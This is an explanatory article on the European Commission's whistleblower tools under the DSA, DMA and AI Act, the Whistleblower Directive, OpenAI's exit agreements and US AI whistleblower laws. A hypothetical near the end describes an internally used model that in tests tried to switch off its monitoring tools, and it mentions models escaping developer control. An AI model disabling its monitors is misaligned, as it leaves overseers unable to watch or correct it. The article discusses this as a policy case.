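# The European Commission's whistleblower channels for the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act

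## What EU law offered whistleblowers before the digital channels

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, runs online channels through which insiders can report, anonymously if they wish, that a technology company is breaking EU law. It opened channels for the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in April 2024 and one for the AI Act in November 2025. A whistleblower here is a person who reports wrongdoing they learned of through work, whether as an employee, contractor, supplier, shareholder, job applicant or former worker. The channels build on two older arrangements. The Commission created an anonymous reporting tool for competition cases in 2017, and a 2019 directive requires member states to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, which means any harm caused by a report, such as dismissal, demotion, harassment or a lawsuit.

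The DSA deals with illegal content and systemic risks on online platforms. The Commission supervises the very large platforms, which have more than 45 million users in the EU, and national authorities supervise most others. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The DMA governs how gatekeepers treat business users, consumers and rivals. Gatekeepers are the largest digital companies, which the Commission has designated because businesses depend on their services to reach users. The Commission alone enforces the DMA, with fines of up to 10% of turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements. The AI Act covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into products such as chatbots. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces the rules on those models and on certain AI systems, and national authorities handle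 most of the rest. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, for practices that the Act bans. They go up to €15 million or 3% for the provider of a general-purpose model, the company that develops it and places it on the EU market.

Much of the conduct that these laws regulate happens out of public sight. An outsider can see that a search engine ranks a rival's service low, but not the instruction that caused it, and few people have read the results of a developer's pre-release tests on a chatbot. The Commission can demand documents, provided it knows what to ask for. According to the European Commission's *Protection for whistleblowers* page, people who work for an organisation or deal with it are often the first to know of wrongdoing. They can tell an investigator where to look.

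### The antitrust tool of 2017

The Commission had already met this problem in competition law. Companies in a cartel secretly agree on prices or on who will win a contract. The Commission learned of most cartels from the members themselves, through a leniency programme that cancels or reduces the fine of a company that confesses. Andreas Stephan (2017), a scholar of competition law, wrote that leniency accounted for about two-thirds of all cartels uncovered, which he called an over-reliance. An employee who knows about a cartel has little use for leniency, because the fine it reduces is the company's.

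On 16 March 2017 the Commission opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers. Wired-Gov's *Antitrust* (2017), a reprint of the press release, describes a system of encrypted messages. An outside company runs the system and, according to EUbusiness' *New whistleblower tool to help EU fight cartels* (2017), passes on the content of each message but not the metadata, the technical traces that could identify the sender. If the sender asks for a reply, the Commission can answer and ask follow-up questions through the same system, so it needs no e-mail address or telephone number. The tool's main advantage over an unsigned letter is that the Commission can ask for details a tip about price fixing needs to be useful, such as which prices are fixed and since when.

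People willing to give their names can instead use an e-mail address or a telephone line, according to the European Commission's antitrust page. The authority then knows who they are but must keep their identity confidential, whereas it does not know who sent an anonymous report. Anonymity gives better protection against a leak or a careless official, but software cannot guarantee it, because the content of a report can point to its source. For example, if four people attended a meeting, an exact account of it lets the company narrow its suspects to those four.

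By January 2023 the tool was receiving about 100 messages a year, according to Competition Intelligence's *European Commission adopts whistleblowing procedure in merger control and state aid cases* (2023), which cites the Commission's announcement. The Commission said the tool had helped it detect unlawful practices earlier and had contributed to the success of its investigations. However, the Commission was assessing its own tool, and the message count does not show how many messages led to action. That month, the Commission extended the tool to cover unlawful state aid and breaches of merger rules. These breaches include "gun-jumping", which Competition Policy International's *EU competition watchdog opens merger whistleblower hotline* describes as merging companies taking steps to combine too early.

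### The Whistleblower Directive

An anonymous tool protects employees only until someone identifies them. After that they depend on legal protection, which in 2017 varied by country and sector. The European Parliament's *Protecting whistle-blowers in the EU* describes fragmented national rules, with EU rules only in specific sectors such as financial services and transport safety. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, set a common minimum level of protection. Member states had until 17 December 2021 to write it into national law.

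The Directive protects people who learned of a breach through work in the private or public sector. Besides employees, it covers the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone who works under a contractor or supplier. It also covers former workers, and applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. Protection against retaliation extends to colleagues and relatives who could suffer because of the report, and to "facilitators", who help a whistleblower report.

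The breach must also fall within an area of law that the Directive covers. The Directive names ten policy areas, including product safety, consumer protection, and privacy and network security, and an annex lists the relevant EU laws in each. It also covers breaches that harm the EU's financial interests and breaches relating to the internal market, including breaches of competition law. The DMA's own text added it to the annex in 2022. The DSA and the AI Act were not in the annex at the end of 2024, though Article 87 of the AI Act separately extends the Directive to breaches of that law. To be covered, an employee who reports a breach of the DSA would have to show that the same facts also fall under a listed law, such as the data protection rules, or argue that the breach relates to the internal market.

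To be protected, whistleblowers must have had "reasonable grounds to believe", at the time of reporting, that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. Reasonable suspicions count, including suspicions of a breach that has not yet happened but very likely will. People who report something false by honest mistake therefore keep their protection, and their motives are irrelevant, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), the text of its report on national implementation. Anyone who knowingly reports false information faces penalties. The scope part of the test also slightly reduces the problem of the annex, because it protects someone who reasonably but wrongly believed a breach was in scope.

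Companies with 50 or more workers must set up an internal channel. Member states must encourage people to use it first where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation, but a whistleblower may go straight to a public authority, through an external channel. The company or authority must acknowledge the report within seven days, though an authority may skip this if the whistleblower asks it to or if a receipt could reveal the whistleblower's identity. The company or authority then has three months to give feedback, which means telling the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do, and why. An authority may take six months in duly justified cases.

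The Directive sets stricter conditions for going public. It protects a person who has already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and has seen no appropriate action within those time limits. It protects a person who goes public at once in only two situations. The first is when the person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. The second is when reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is itself involved.

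Suppose an engineer at a gatekeeper reports that the company secretly favours its own services in its rankings, which the DMA forbids, and loses her job two months later. In court she has to establish that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the dismissal was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Lawyers call this a reversed burden of proof, because the person alleging retaliation would ordinarily have to prove it. In *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, Nowers and Terracol (2026) find "duly justified grounds" loose enough for an employer to construct some other reason for the dismissal. The engineer would have the same protection if she had reported anonymously and the company had later identified her. She would still need to show that the report was hers, so it is useful to keep proof of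 sending it.

The Directive frees whistleblowers from liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement or any other restriction on disclosure, so long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An employment contract cannot waive these rights. The same test of necessity applies to trade secrets. A report that meets the Directive's conditions counts as a lawful disclosure, and the authority that receives the secret may use it only as far as proper follow-up requires. Copying internal documents brings no liability either, unless obtaining them was a crime in its own right, as hacking into a system could be. The Directive does not change the rules on classified information or on lawyers' and doctors' professional privilege, so a company's lawyer is in a weaker position than its engineers.

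### What changes when the report goes to Brussels

Most of the Directive's duties fall on "competent authorities", which it defines as national authorities only. Its last article addresses it to the member states. The Commission proposed the Directive and enforces it, but when it receives reports it is not bound by the deadlines of seven days and three or six months, the rules on trained staff and telephone lines, or the article requiring member states to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. Other law does bind it, such as the EU institutions' own data protection regulation. A promise of a prompt reply on a Commission channel is the Commission's own undertaking, not a right under the Directive.

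Article 6(4) gives people who report to EU institutions the same protection against their employers, on the same conditions, as people who report to a national authority, provided that the breach is within the Directive's scope. An engineer who reports a DMA breach to the Commission can therefore rely on the reversed burden of proof and the exemption from liability.

A whistleblower may go public when an authority has taken no appropriate action within three or six months. That time limit comes from the article on national authorities, and the articles do not make clear whether it also applies to reports to the Commission. Article 6(4) suggests that it should. A cautious lawyer might still advise a client who has had no reply from the Commission to report to a national authority as well before speaking to a journalist.

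Whistleblowers also have to enforce their protection in national courts. Under general EU law, a worker cannot invoke a directive directly against a private employer. The courts must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite national law. Two people who send the Commission the same report from different countries can therefore have different protection.

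### How member states carried it out

Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden met the deadline of December 2021. The European Commission opened proceedings against the other 24 states the next month and later took six of them to the Court of Justice. In a July 2024 report, the Commission assessed the states that had declared their laws complete by the end of 2023. It found that all of them had adopted the main provisions, but it listed faults under almost every article.

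Several of those faults directly affect people who report technology companies to the Commission. Some states had not explicitly protected people who report to EU institutions. Several had left out laws added to the annex after 2019, and the DMA is one of those additions. Roughly half had not properly defined breaches relating to the internal market, the category a DSA whistleblower might have to fall back on. Several obliged people to report internally first or allowed direct external reports only in specific circumstances, and a few appeared to take the whistleblower's motive into account. Several required whistleblowers to prove more than the Directive allows, and one limited the reversal of the burden of proof to two years. About half had not correctly implemented the exemption for people who obtain internal documents.

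The Court of Justice has so far penalised member states for adopting whistleblower laws late. It ruled against Poland in April 2024 and against five more states on 6 March 2025 (Court of Justice of the EU, *Five Member States are ordered to pay financial penalties*, 2025). It ordered Germany to pay €34 million, the Czech Republic €2.3 million, Hungary €1.75 million, Luxembourg €375,000 and Estonia €500,000, plus €1,500 a day if Estonia still had no complete law. Germany had argued, among other things, that its 2021 election interrupted the legislative process. The Court answered that a state cannot use domestic circumstances as an excuse, according to eucrim's *ECJ Ordered Several Member States to Financial Penalties*.

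All 27 member states now have a whistleblower protection law, but none fully complies with the EU directive, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), which campaign groups maintain. As of April 2026, the tracker had recorded no enforcement action over the substantive faults the Commission had found two years earlier. The Commission did act when Slovakia moved to abolish its whistleblower protection office. The Slovak government backed down, and the Commission closed the case in July 2026, the newspaper Pravda reported in *Brusel ukončil konanie proti Slovensku po zrušení zmien v ochrane oznamovateľov*.

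The Directive is now under review. It required the Commission to evaluate its effects by 17 December 2025, but the Commission later moved the date to 2026. A public consultation ran from 28 January to 22 April 2026. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, reports in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* that many of the people it consulted find the scope too narrow, particularly on social and workplace issues. Widening it would mean reopening the text, which Nowers and Terracol argue against. They expect business groups to use a revision to raise the threshold for internal channels from 50 workers to 250, and they consider poor national laws and weak enforcement a much larger problem than the Directive's wording. The evaluation was still under way on 27 November 2026, when experts from the member states met in Brussels with the preliminary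 findings of the supporting study on their agenda, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev* by Slovenia's anti-corruption commission, the Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije.

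## The tools for the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, 2023 to 2024

While the EU was negotiating the DSA, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, showed how much a platform's internal documents can reveal. She left in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages and gave them to the Wall Street Journal and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 8 November 2021 she testified before the European Parliament's internal market committee. The European Parliament (2022) adopted its amendments to the DSA in January 2022 and the final text that July.

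Some of the documents contained unpublished Facebook research. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that the research could not support broad conclusions. Other documents contradicted Facebook's assurance to its Oversight Board, a panel that reviews its moderation decisions, that a programme of special treatment for prominent users affected only a small number of decisions. The programme included at least 5.8 million users in 2020, according to internal figures.

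The Commission's 2020 proposal for the DSA, made before Haugen's disclosures, already required the largest platforms to assess the risks they create. Her documents showed why a regulator should not rely on the companies' own accounts. An official who knows that a study exists can demand it and compare the company's risk assessment with what its researchers wrote.

The Commission designated the first very large platforms under the Digital Services Act in April 2023, and by December it had designated 20 platforms and two search engines, according to the European Commission's *overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission’s tasks* (2025). In September 2023 it designated six gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Booking followed in May 2024, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on Regulation (EU)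 2022/1925* (2025).

The Commission had no dedicated whistleblower channel for the DSA or the DMA in 2023. Article 27 of the DMA allowed third parties to inform the Commission or a national authority about a gatekeeper's conduct, but it did not provide an anonymous route or require the authorities to act on the information. An employee who wanted anonymity could have used the 2017 antitrust tool if the conduct also appeared to breach competition law. The tool would rarely have helped someone with evidence about other matters, such as a platform's risks to children.

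The Commission opened its first DSA proceedings, against X, in December 2023, and its first DMA investigations on 25 March 2024. It did not announce the whistleblower tools for the two laws until five weeks later, on 30 April. Hinck and van den Boom (2025), in *Closing information gaps in DMA enforcement*, see this sequence as a sign that outside informants were a low priority.

### What people can report, and how

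The DSA tool takes inside information about very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Securing the Digital Space* page lists content moderation, advertising and recommender systems, which choose what each user sees. It also lists children's rights, elections, public health and security, and how companies assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights.

The DSA tool is meant for reports of systemic problems, such as one from an employee who has a copy of an internal instruction that causes thousands of wrongful deletions. The Commission will not intervene in a dispute over a single moderation decision. A user whose video was deleted can challenge the decision with the platform or complain to the national digital services coordinator, the authority that oversees the DSA in a member state.

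The DMA tool covers any breach of the obligations in Articles 5, 6 and 7 of that law. The European Commission's *Whistleblower tool* page gives four examples:

- self-preferencing, such as a search engine that ranks its owner's travel service above a rival's;
- combining personal data from different services without the user's consent;
- using business users' non-public data, as a marketplace would if it studied its sellers' sales figures to decide which products to copy;
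- parity clauses, which stop a business from offering better terms elsewhere.

Some of these breaches are easier for outsiders to see than others. A parity clause appears in a contract that every affected business has read, but the use of sellers' data may leave no trace outside the company. Insider evidence is therefore most useful for detecting the misuse of data.

The intended users of the DMA tool are less clear. The launch announcement invited "interested parties" to report (European Commission, 2024), but the European Commission's *Citizens and Whistleblower Portal* directs only employees, former employees and others with inside knowledge to the tool. It directs citizens to a contact form, and businesses that use a gatekeeper's services to a separate portal for developers. Insiders can also report on companies that may become gatekeepers.

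Both tools accept reports in any of the EU's 24 official languages and evidence in any format, including memos, e-mails, data, internal research and records of decisions. Reports can cover past, present or future conduct, so an employee can report a plan before the company carries it out.

Hinck and van den Boom describe the procedure in the DMA tool. An online form asks for the facts and the person's relationship to the gatekeeper, and it accepts file uploads. The person then chooses whether to leave contact details. Either way, they get a secure inbox where the Commission can ask questions and report progress. People who leave no contact details have to check the inbox for messages, and the Commission has set itself no deadline for sending them.

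The software encrypts reports in transit and in storage, so anyone who intercepts or copies them cannot read them without the key. According to the launch announcement, an independent body has certified the tools. Encryption does not stop an employer from seeing which websites a company laptop has visited. Hinck and van den Boom mention in a shorter article that the DMA tool's advice is to avoid work devices.

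Whether a report is anonymous or confidential also affects how useful it is. The Commission finds it harder to verify a claim when it does not know who made it. The accused company also has a right to defend itself, which is harder if it cannot question the source. It is safer for everyone if the Commission treats the report as a lead. If an anonymous engineer gives the title and date of a memo, the Commission can order the company to produce it and rely on the company's own copy.

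### Unequal legal protection

MLex's *Digital platforms whistleblower tools rolled out by EU Commission* (2024) quotes the Commission's promise that people could report "without fear of reprisal". If a company identifies a whistleblower, that person's protection from reprisal depends on the law, and the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act differ in the protection they provide.

The Commission's original DMA proposal had no protection for whistleblowers, according to Hinck and van den Boom, but Article 43 of the final law applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of DMA breaches. Under Article 5(6), gatekeepers also may not prevent business users or end users from raising breaches with public authorities.

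Some member states have not updated their laws to match. Prighter's *Recital 103* (2025) reproduces a passage of the DMA's preamble under which the Directive applies to DMA reports even without national measures. A preamble guides interpretation but does not bind a court, so the usual obstacle to invoking a directive against a private employer remains. The worker's best argument is that Article 43 is part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Hinck and van den Boom still consider the law too uncertain for someone deciding whether to risk their job.

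Hinck and van den Boom see a larger gap for business users. They read the Directive as covering an app developer that depends on a gatekeeper, but most of its examples of retaliation are things an employer does, such as withholding a promotion. A gatekeeper can lower a developer's ranking, or change its terms for a whole group of businesses in a way that hurts the one that complained. Even with the burden of proof reversed, the developer may struggle to show that anything happened to it in particular. Retaliation can also be overt. In March 2024 Apple closed a developer account of Epic Games, which had fought its App Store rules in court and before regulators. Hinck and van den Boom treat this as retaliation. Apple restored the account within days.

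Article 43 of the DMA amends the Whistleblower Directive, but the DSA has no equivalent provision, although Parliament voted on both laws on the same day. The DSA's final articles, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, amend the directive on electronic commerce and the directive that lets consumer organisations bring collective lawsuits.

A person who reports a DSA breach must therefore find protection under another law, and the chance of finding it depends on the subject of the report. Advertising that targets children through their personal data may also breach data protection law, which the Directive covers. A marketplace that ignores dangerous goods may also breach product safety law. An employee who reports that a recommender system promotes self-harm videos, or that a company falsified its assessment of election risks, may find that none of the laws listed in the Directive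 applies.

That employee could argue that the breach falls into the Directive's internal market category. The DSA's full title calls it a regulation "on a Single Market For Digital Services", and its legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. But many of the laws in the annex have the same legal basis, and there would have been little reason to list them if that basis were enough.

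Three other protections could help:

- Article 2(2) of the Directive, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, allows member states to protect reports in further areas of law, so the answer may depend on the country.
- The Directive's allowance for reasonable mistakes about scope may help, because an employee could point out that the Commission itself had invited the report and promised safety from reprisal.
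- The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets shields people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. It protects them against a trade secrets claim, but not against dismissal.

None of these protects whistleblowers as securely as the DMA's express provision, so staying anonymous matters more for a DSA whistleblower.

### Few reports and no credited case

The European Commission received 20 submissions through the DMA tool in 2024. The tool was open for eight months of that year, so the annual rate was about 30, compared with about 100 for the antitrust tool. However, the antitrust tool covers every industry, while the DMA applied to only seven companies.

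There is no published 2025 figure for the DMA tool. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) does not mention the tool, though it reports that gatekeepers notified 36 planned acquisitions that year. The Commission has published no count for the DSA tool for any year. Its cost reports, including *overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission’s tasks* (2026), mention the DSA tool only as an expense that the very large platforms pay for through their supervisory fees.

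The Commission has not publicly credited a DSA or DMA case to a whistleblower. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists the evidence behind its first assessment of the DMA. The list includes compliance reports, workshops and talks with gatekeepers, but not whistleblower reports. By then the Commission had opened seven DMA non-compliance investigations, five of them before the tool existed. Those five include both cases that ended in fines, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta in April 2025. A tip through the tool cannot have started either case, though one could have supplied evidence later.

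Both cases also concerned public conduct. Apple's restrictions on app developers were in its business terms, and Meta had announced that users could choose between paying and letting it combine their data. The first DSA fine, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned its paid verification badge, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, all of which outsiders could examine. The Commission may have begun with breaches that it could prove without insiders.

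The lack of a case publicly credited to the tools is weak evidence that they have failed, because the Commission has good reason not to disclose one. There were only 20 submissions, so if the Commission announced that one had led to an investigation, the company would start looking for the source.

Hinck and van den Boom argue that insiders who do not trust the system, or see nothing to gain from it, will stay silent. Competition law offers leniency to cartel members and lets formal complainants see parts of the file and be heard. DMA whistleblowers get neither benefit, do not know how much evidence the Commission needs before it acts, and may never learn what it did with their report. Hinck and van den Boom's criticism of the tool's design is strong, but they inferred it from incentives and did not survey employees. A low number of reports could equally mean that people do not know the tool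 exists.

A handful of documents may also be enough, but only if they are the right ones and someone acts on them. Haugen was one person, and her files informed debate on two continents. Hinck and van den Boom cite Dutch research showing that most tips to competition authorities are not worth investigating, so more tips would not necessarily mean better evidence. But Haugen's documents had their effect largely because newspapers published them, and a confidential report creates no public pressure.

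The figure of 20 is consistent with either account. It would help to know how many submissions included internal documents, how many received a reply and how many led to a request for information. The Commission could publish these totals each year without identifying anyone.

Hinck and van den Boom suggest that national competition authorities could serve as a first point of contact and that gatekeepers could be required to open internal reporting channels to business users. Their most far-reaching proposal would give informants formal rights in proceedings, but this could slow down a law that the EU designed to be faster than competition law. In its April 2026 review, the Commission decided that the DMA did not need amending, which for now rules out any proposal that requires new legislation. The Commission could still publish what evidence it needs, when it will reply and who can see a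 whistleblower's name.

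## The AI Act's whistleblower article and the debate about AI company insiders, 2023 to 2025

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them, so the Act does not have the DSA's gap in whistleblower protection. The article is one sentence long. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's web page *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* shows it alongside recital 172, the matching passage of the preamble, which repeats the rule without adding detail.

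Some websites have a longer version of the AI Act's Article 87. INNOQ's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, for example, includes a second paragraph that obliges authorities to set up reporting mechanisms. The enacted article has no second paragraph, so a whistleblower cannot rely on that duty in court.

The European Parliament added the article to the Commission's proposal on 14 June 2023, in amendments that passed by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament's version, published on EUR-Lex, used "breaches" where the final law uses "infringements", but the rule was the same. Parliament also proposed a recital under which the Directive had "full application" to academics, designers, developers, project contributors, auditors, product managers and engineers, among others. The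 final law has no such list. Its omission made little difference to most of these people, because the Directive already covers anyone who learns of a breach through work for the company. The list would have been most useful to academics who study a company's model from outside, because their position under the Directive is less certain.

Article 87 did not add the AI Act to the Directive's annex, so a national whistleblower law that copies the annex needs a separate update to include the Act. Member states had not yet made that update in mid-2025, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch, who work for two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

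Article 87 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The chapter on general-purpose AI models applied a year earlier, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* shows. For that year the companies had duties under the Act, but employees who reported a breach could not yet rely on Article 87.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In the months before the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a dispute at OpenAI drew public attention to what AI companies' employees are allowed to say. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing employees from ever criticising the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a passage according to which even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it.

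Employees who broke the agreement risked their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan, later wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that former employees stood to lose all of it. The sums can be large. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic, a rival developer, at about $557,000 a year, with equity making up 44% to 57% of it.

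Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo then reported that leaked documents showed he and other executives had signed papers containing it. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also removed the clause from its exit papers and released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised.

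On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other benefits;
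- to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let employees raise concerns openly, including in public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The letter's signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public. The Directive sets a similar order, but it protects only reports about breaches of law. The signatories complained that existing protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

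The letter contained few facts that an outsider could check. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the group had made one specific allegation, that Microsoft had put a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper safety testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. The signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies themselves.

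In a separate complaint on 1 July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's contracts. They called for a federal investigation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, citing the Washington Post, reports that they alleged the agreements could penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators. They also alleged that the agreements made workers waive their right to the payments US law offers whistleblowers.

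OpenAI and the SEC did not immediately comment, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Republican senator Charles Grassley then asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed the agreements. He also asked how often employees had requested to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had let them (Grassley, 2024).

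The Directive overrides such agreements only for reports of breaches within its scope, so an employee in the EU could still have faced trouble under an agreement like OpenAI's for publicly criticising a product that broke no law.

### The companies' case for secrecy, and their policies

The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. The companies also have a security reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of how a developer guards its model could help someone steal the model.

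Both concerns are much stronger against publication than against a confidential report to a regulator. The open letter's signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and the Directive applies a similar test of necessity to trade secrets. Reports can still leak from a regulator, so the companies have good reason to care how it stores them, but that is an argument for making the channel secure rather than for leaving whistleblowers unprotected.

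OpenAI opened an anonymous telephone and web line for its employees in April 2024, a month before the dispute over the exit agreements. According to OpenAI, its policy confirms their right to report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), dated October, defined an AI safety concern as a violation of the law, regulations or company policies. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, applies to any concern about "the safety or societal impact of OpenAI's technology". An employee who thinks a lawful product is dangerous can therefore use the newer policy without naming a rule the company has broken.

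AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company its findings. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies, though AIWI had little to compare it with. In company answers collected for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public policy, while xAI and Anthropic had unpublished policies. The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. The Information later reported that Anthropic had taken similar steps before OpenAI's update.

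AIWI is campaigning for companies to publish these policies so that outsiders can judge them and job applicants can compare them. It argues that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's policy. Publication would help employees know and understand the policy, but trust depends more on how the company treats people who use it, which readers cannot learn from the text.

### Breach of law or serious danger

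Whistleblower laws can protect reports that an employer broke a rule, reports of serious danger whether or not anyone broke a rule, or both. Ganz and Koch want AI laws to protect both, because people can't report a violation if no law covers the danger. AI companies develop new capabilities faster than legislators write rules for them, so the people who first notice a danger may be in this position.

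A test based on breaches is easier to apply because the employee, the company and a court can all compare the conduct with a written rule. Experts often disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous, so under a test based on danger, a researcher could disclose a company's secrets to an official after failing to persuade colleagues. Ganz and Koch would limit that risk by requiring a reasonable belief, which they define as one that a person of similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances.

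The choice matters less in the EU than readers of the open letter might think, because failing to address many dangers is a breach of the AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, must assess and reduce that risk. An employee who sees a provider ignore evidence that such a model helps people build biological weapons can report a breach of that duty. Koivula and Koch add that the Directive also covers attempts to get around a law's purpose while following its wording.

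An engineer who works in the EU for the provider of such a model might discover that hundreds of colleagues could copy its weights, the numbers set through training that a thief would need to run the model. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity protection, so she would have a breach to report, and she would not have to show that anyone had stolen the weights. Koivula and Koch use inadequate cybersecurity as an example of what a whistleblower can report with the Directive's protection once Article 87 applies.

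A year later she learns that the company is using a new model to write its software and run its experiments. In tests the model tried to switch off the tools that monitor it, but managers kept using it. No customer has access to it. The research organisation METR notes in a guide to AI safety laws that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The company could therefore argue that the Act's duties do not yet apply and that she has no breach to report.

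The engineer could answer that writing the company's everyday software is ordinary business use, which the exclusion for research does not cover. If the company plans to sell the model soon without fixing the problem, she could report a breach that is very likely to happen. She might also be protected if she was wrong about the scope but had reasonable grounds for her belief. However, she would risk her job by relying on these arguments, and Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks that arise only from internal use.

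Parliament had seen a similar problem in 2023. Its position would have exempted research and testing on AI systems before they reached the market, and allowed the Commission to define the exemption more closely to prevent abuse.

### The American alternatives

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses both tests. It protects employees in California who are responsible for assessing or managing risk when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the developer need not have broken any law. According to METR, SB 53 protects all other employees in the state when they report that a developer broke SB 53 or another state or federal law.

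SB 53 also deals directly with internal use. Every three months, large developers must normally send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If the engineer worked in California and her job included managing risk, she could report the monitoring failure as a danger, provided it was serious enough. If her job did not include managing risk, she would need evidence of a breach, such as a false statement about the risk.

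The danger test is narrow in other ways. To count as catastrophic, a risk must threaten to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve one of the routes the law lists, such as chemical or biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. Ganz and Koch would drop the list because unforeseen dangers are the most likely to be missing from it.

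Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its ban on retaliation for reporting violations does not list who may receive the reports, so METR thinks it may also protect people who go to the press.

Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect whistleblowers who report breaches of federal law or substantial and specific dangers from AI to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, it would not require those who report such dangers to be risk staff. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Whistleblower Network News was still running a petition for it. The engineer's second report would fit most easily under this bill.

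### Evidence that whistleblowing works

Advocates of whistleblower protection often point to its record of exposing fraud. Ganz and Koch, citing a 2018 law review article, write that whistleblower protections expose 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The figures seem to come from a 2016 survey in which the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, asked its members about cases they had investigated.

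If so, the 40% is the share of detected frauds that came to light through a tip, and nobody knows how many went undetected. Some of the tips came from customers and suppliers rather than employees, and the survey did not measure how many people would have stayed silent without legal protection. The figure is good evidence that people often notice what auditors miss, but weak evidence about the effect of a whistleblower law.

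The 40% figure also cannot predict what share of AI Act breaches insiders will reveal. A bookkeeper who finds an invoice for goods that never arrived has fairly clear evidence of fraud. A researcher who thinks a company tested its model too lightly is making a technical judgement, and the official who receives the report needs enough expertise to assess it. But regulators know less about the inside of an AI company than about ordinary accounts, so a good tip could be more useful to them.

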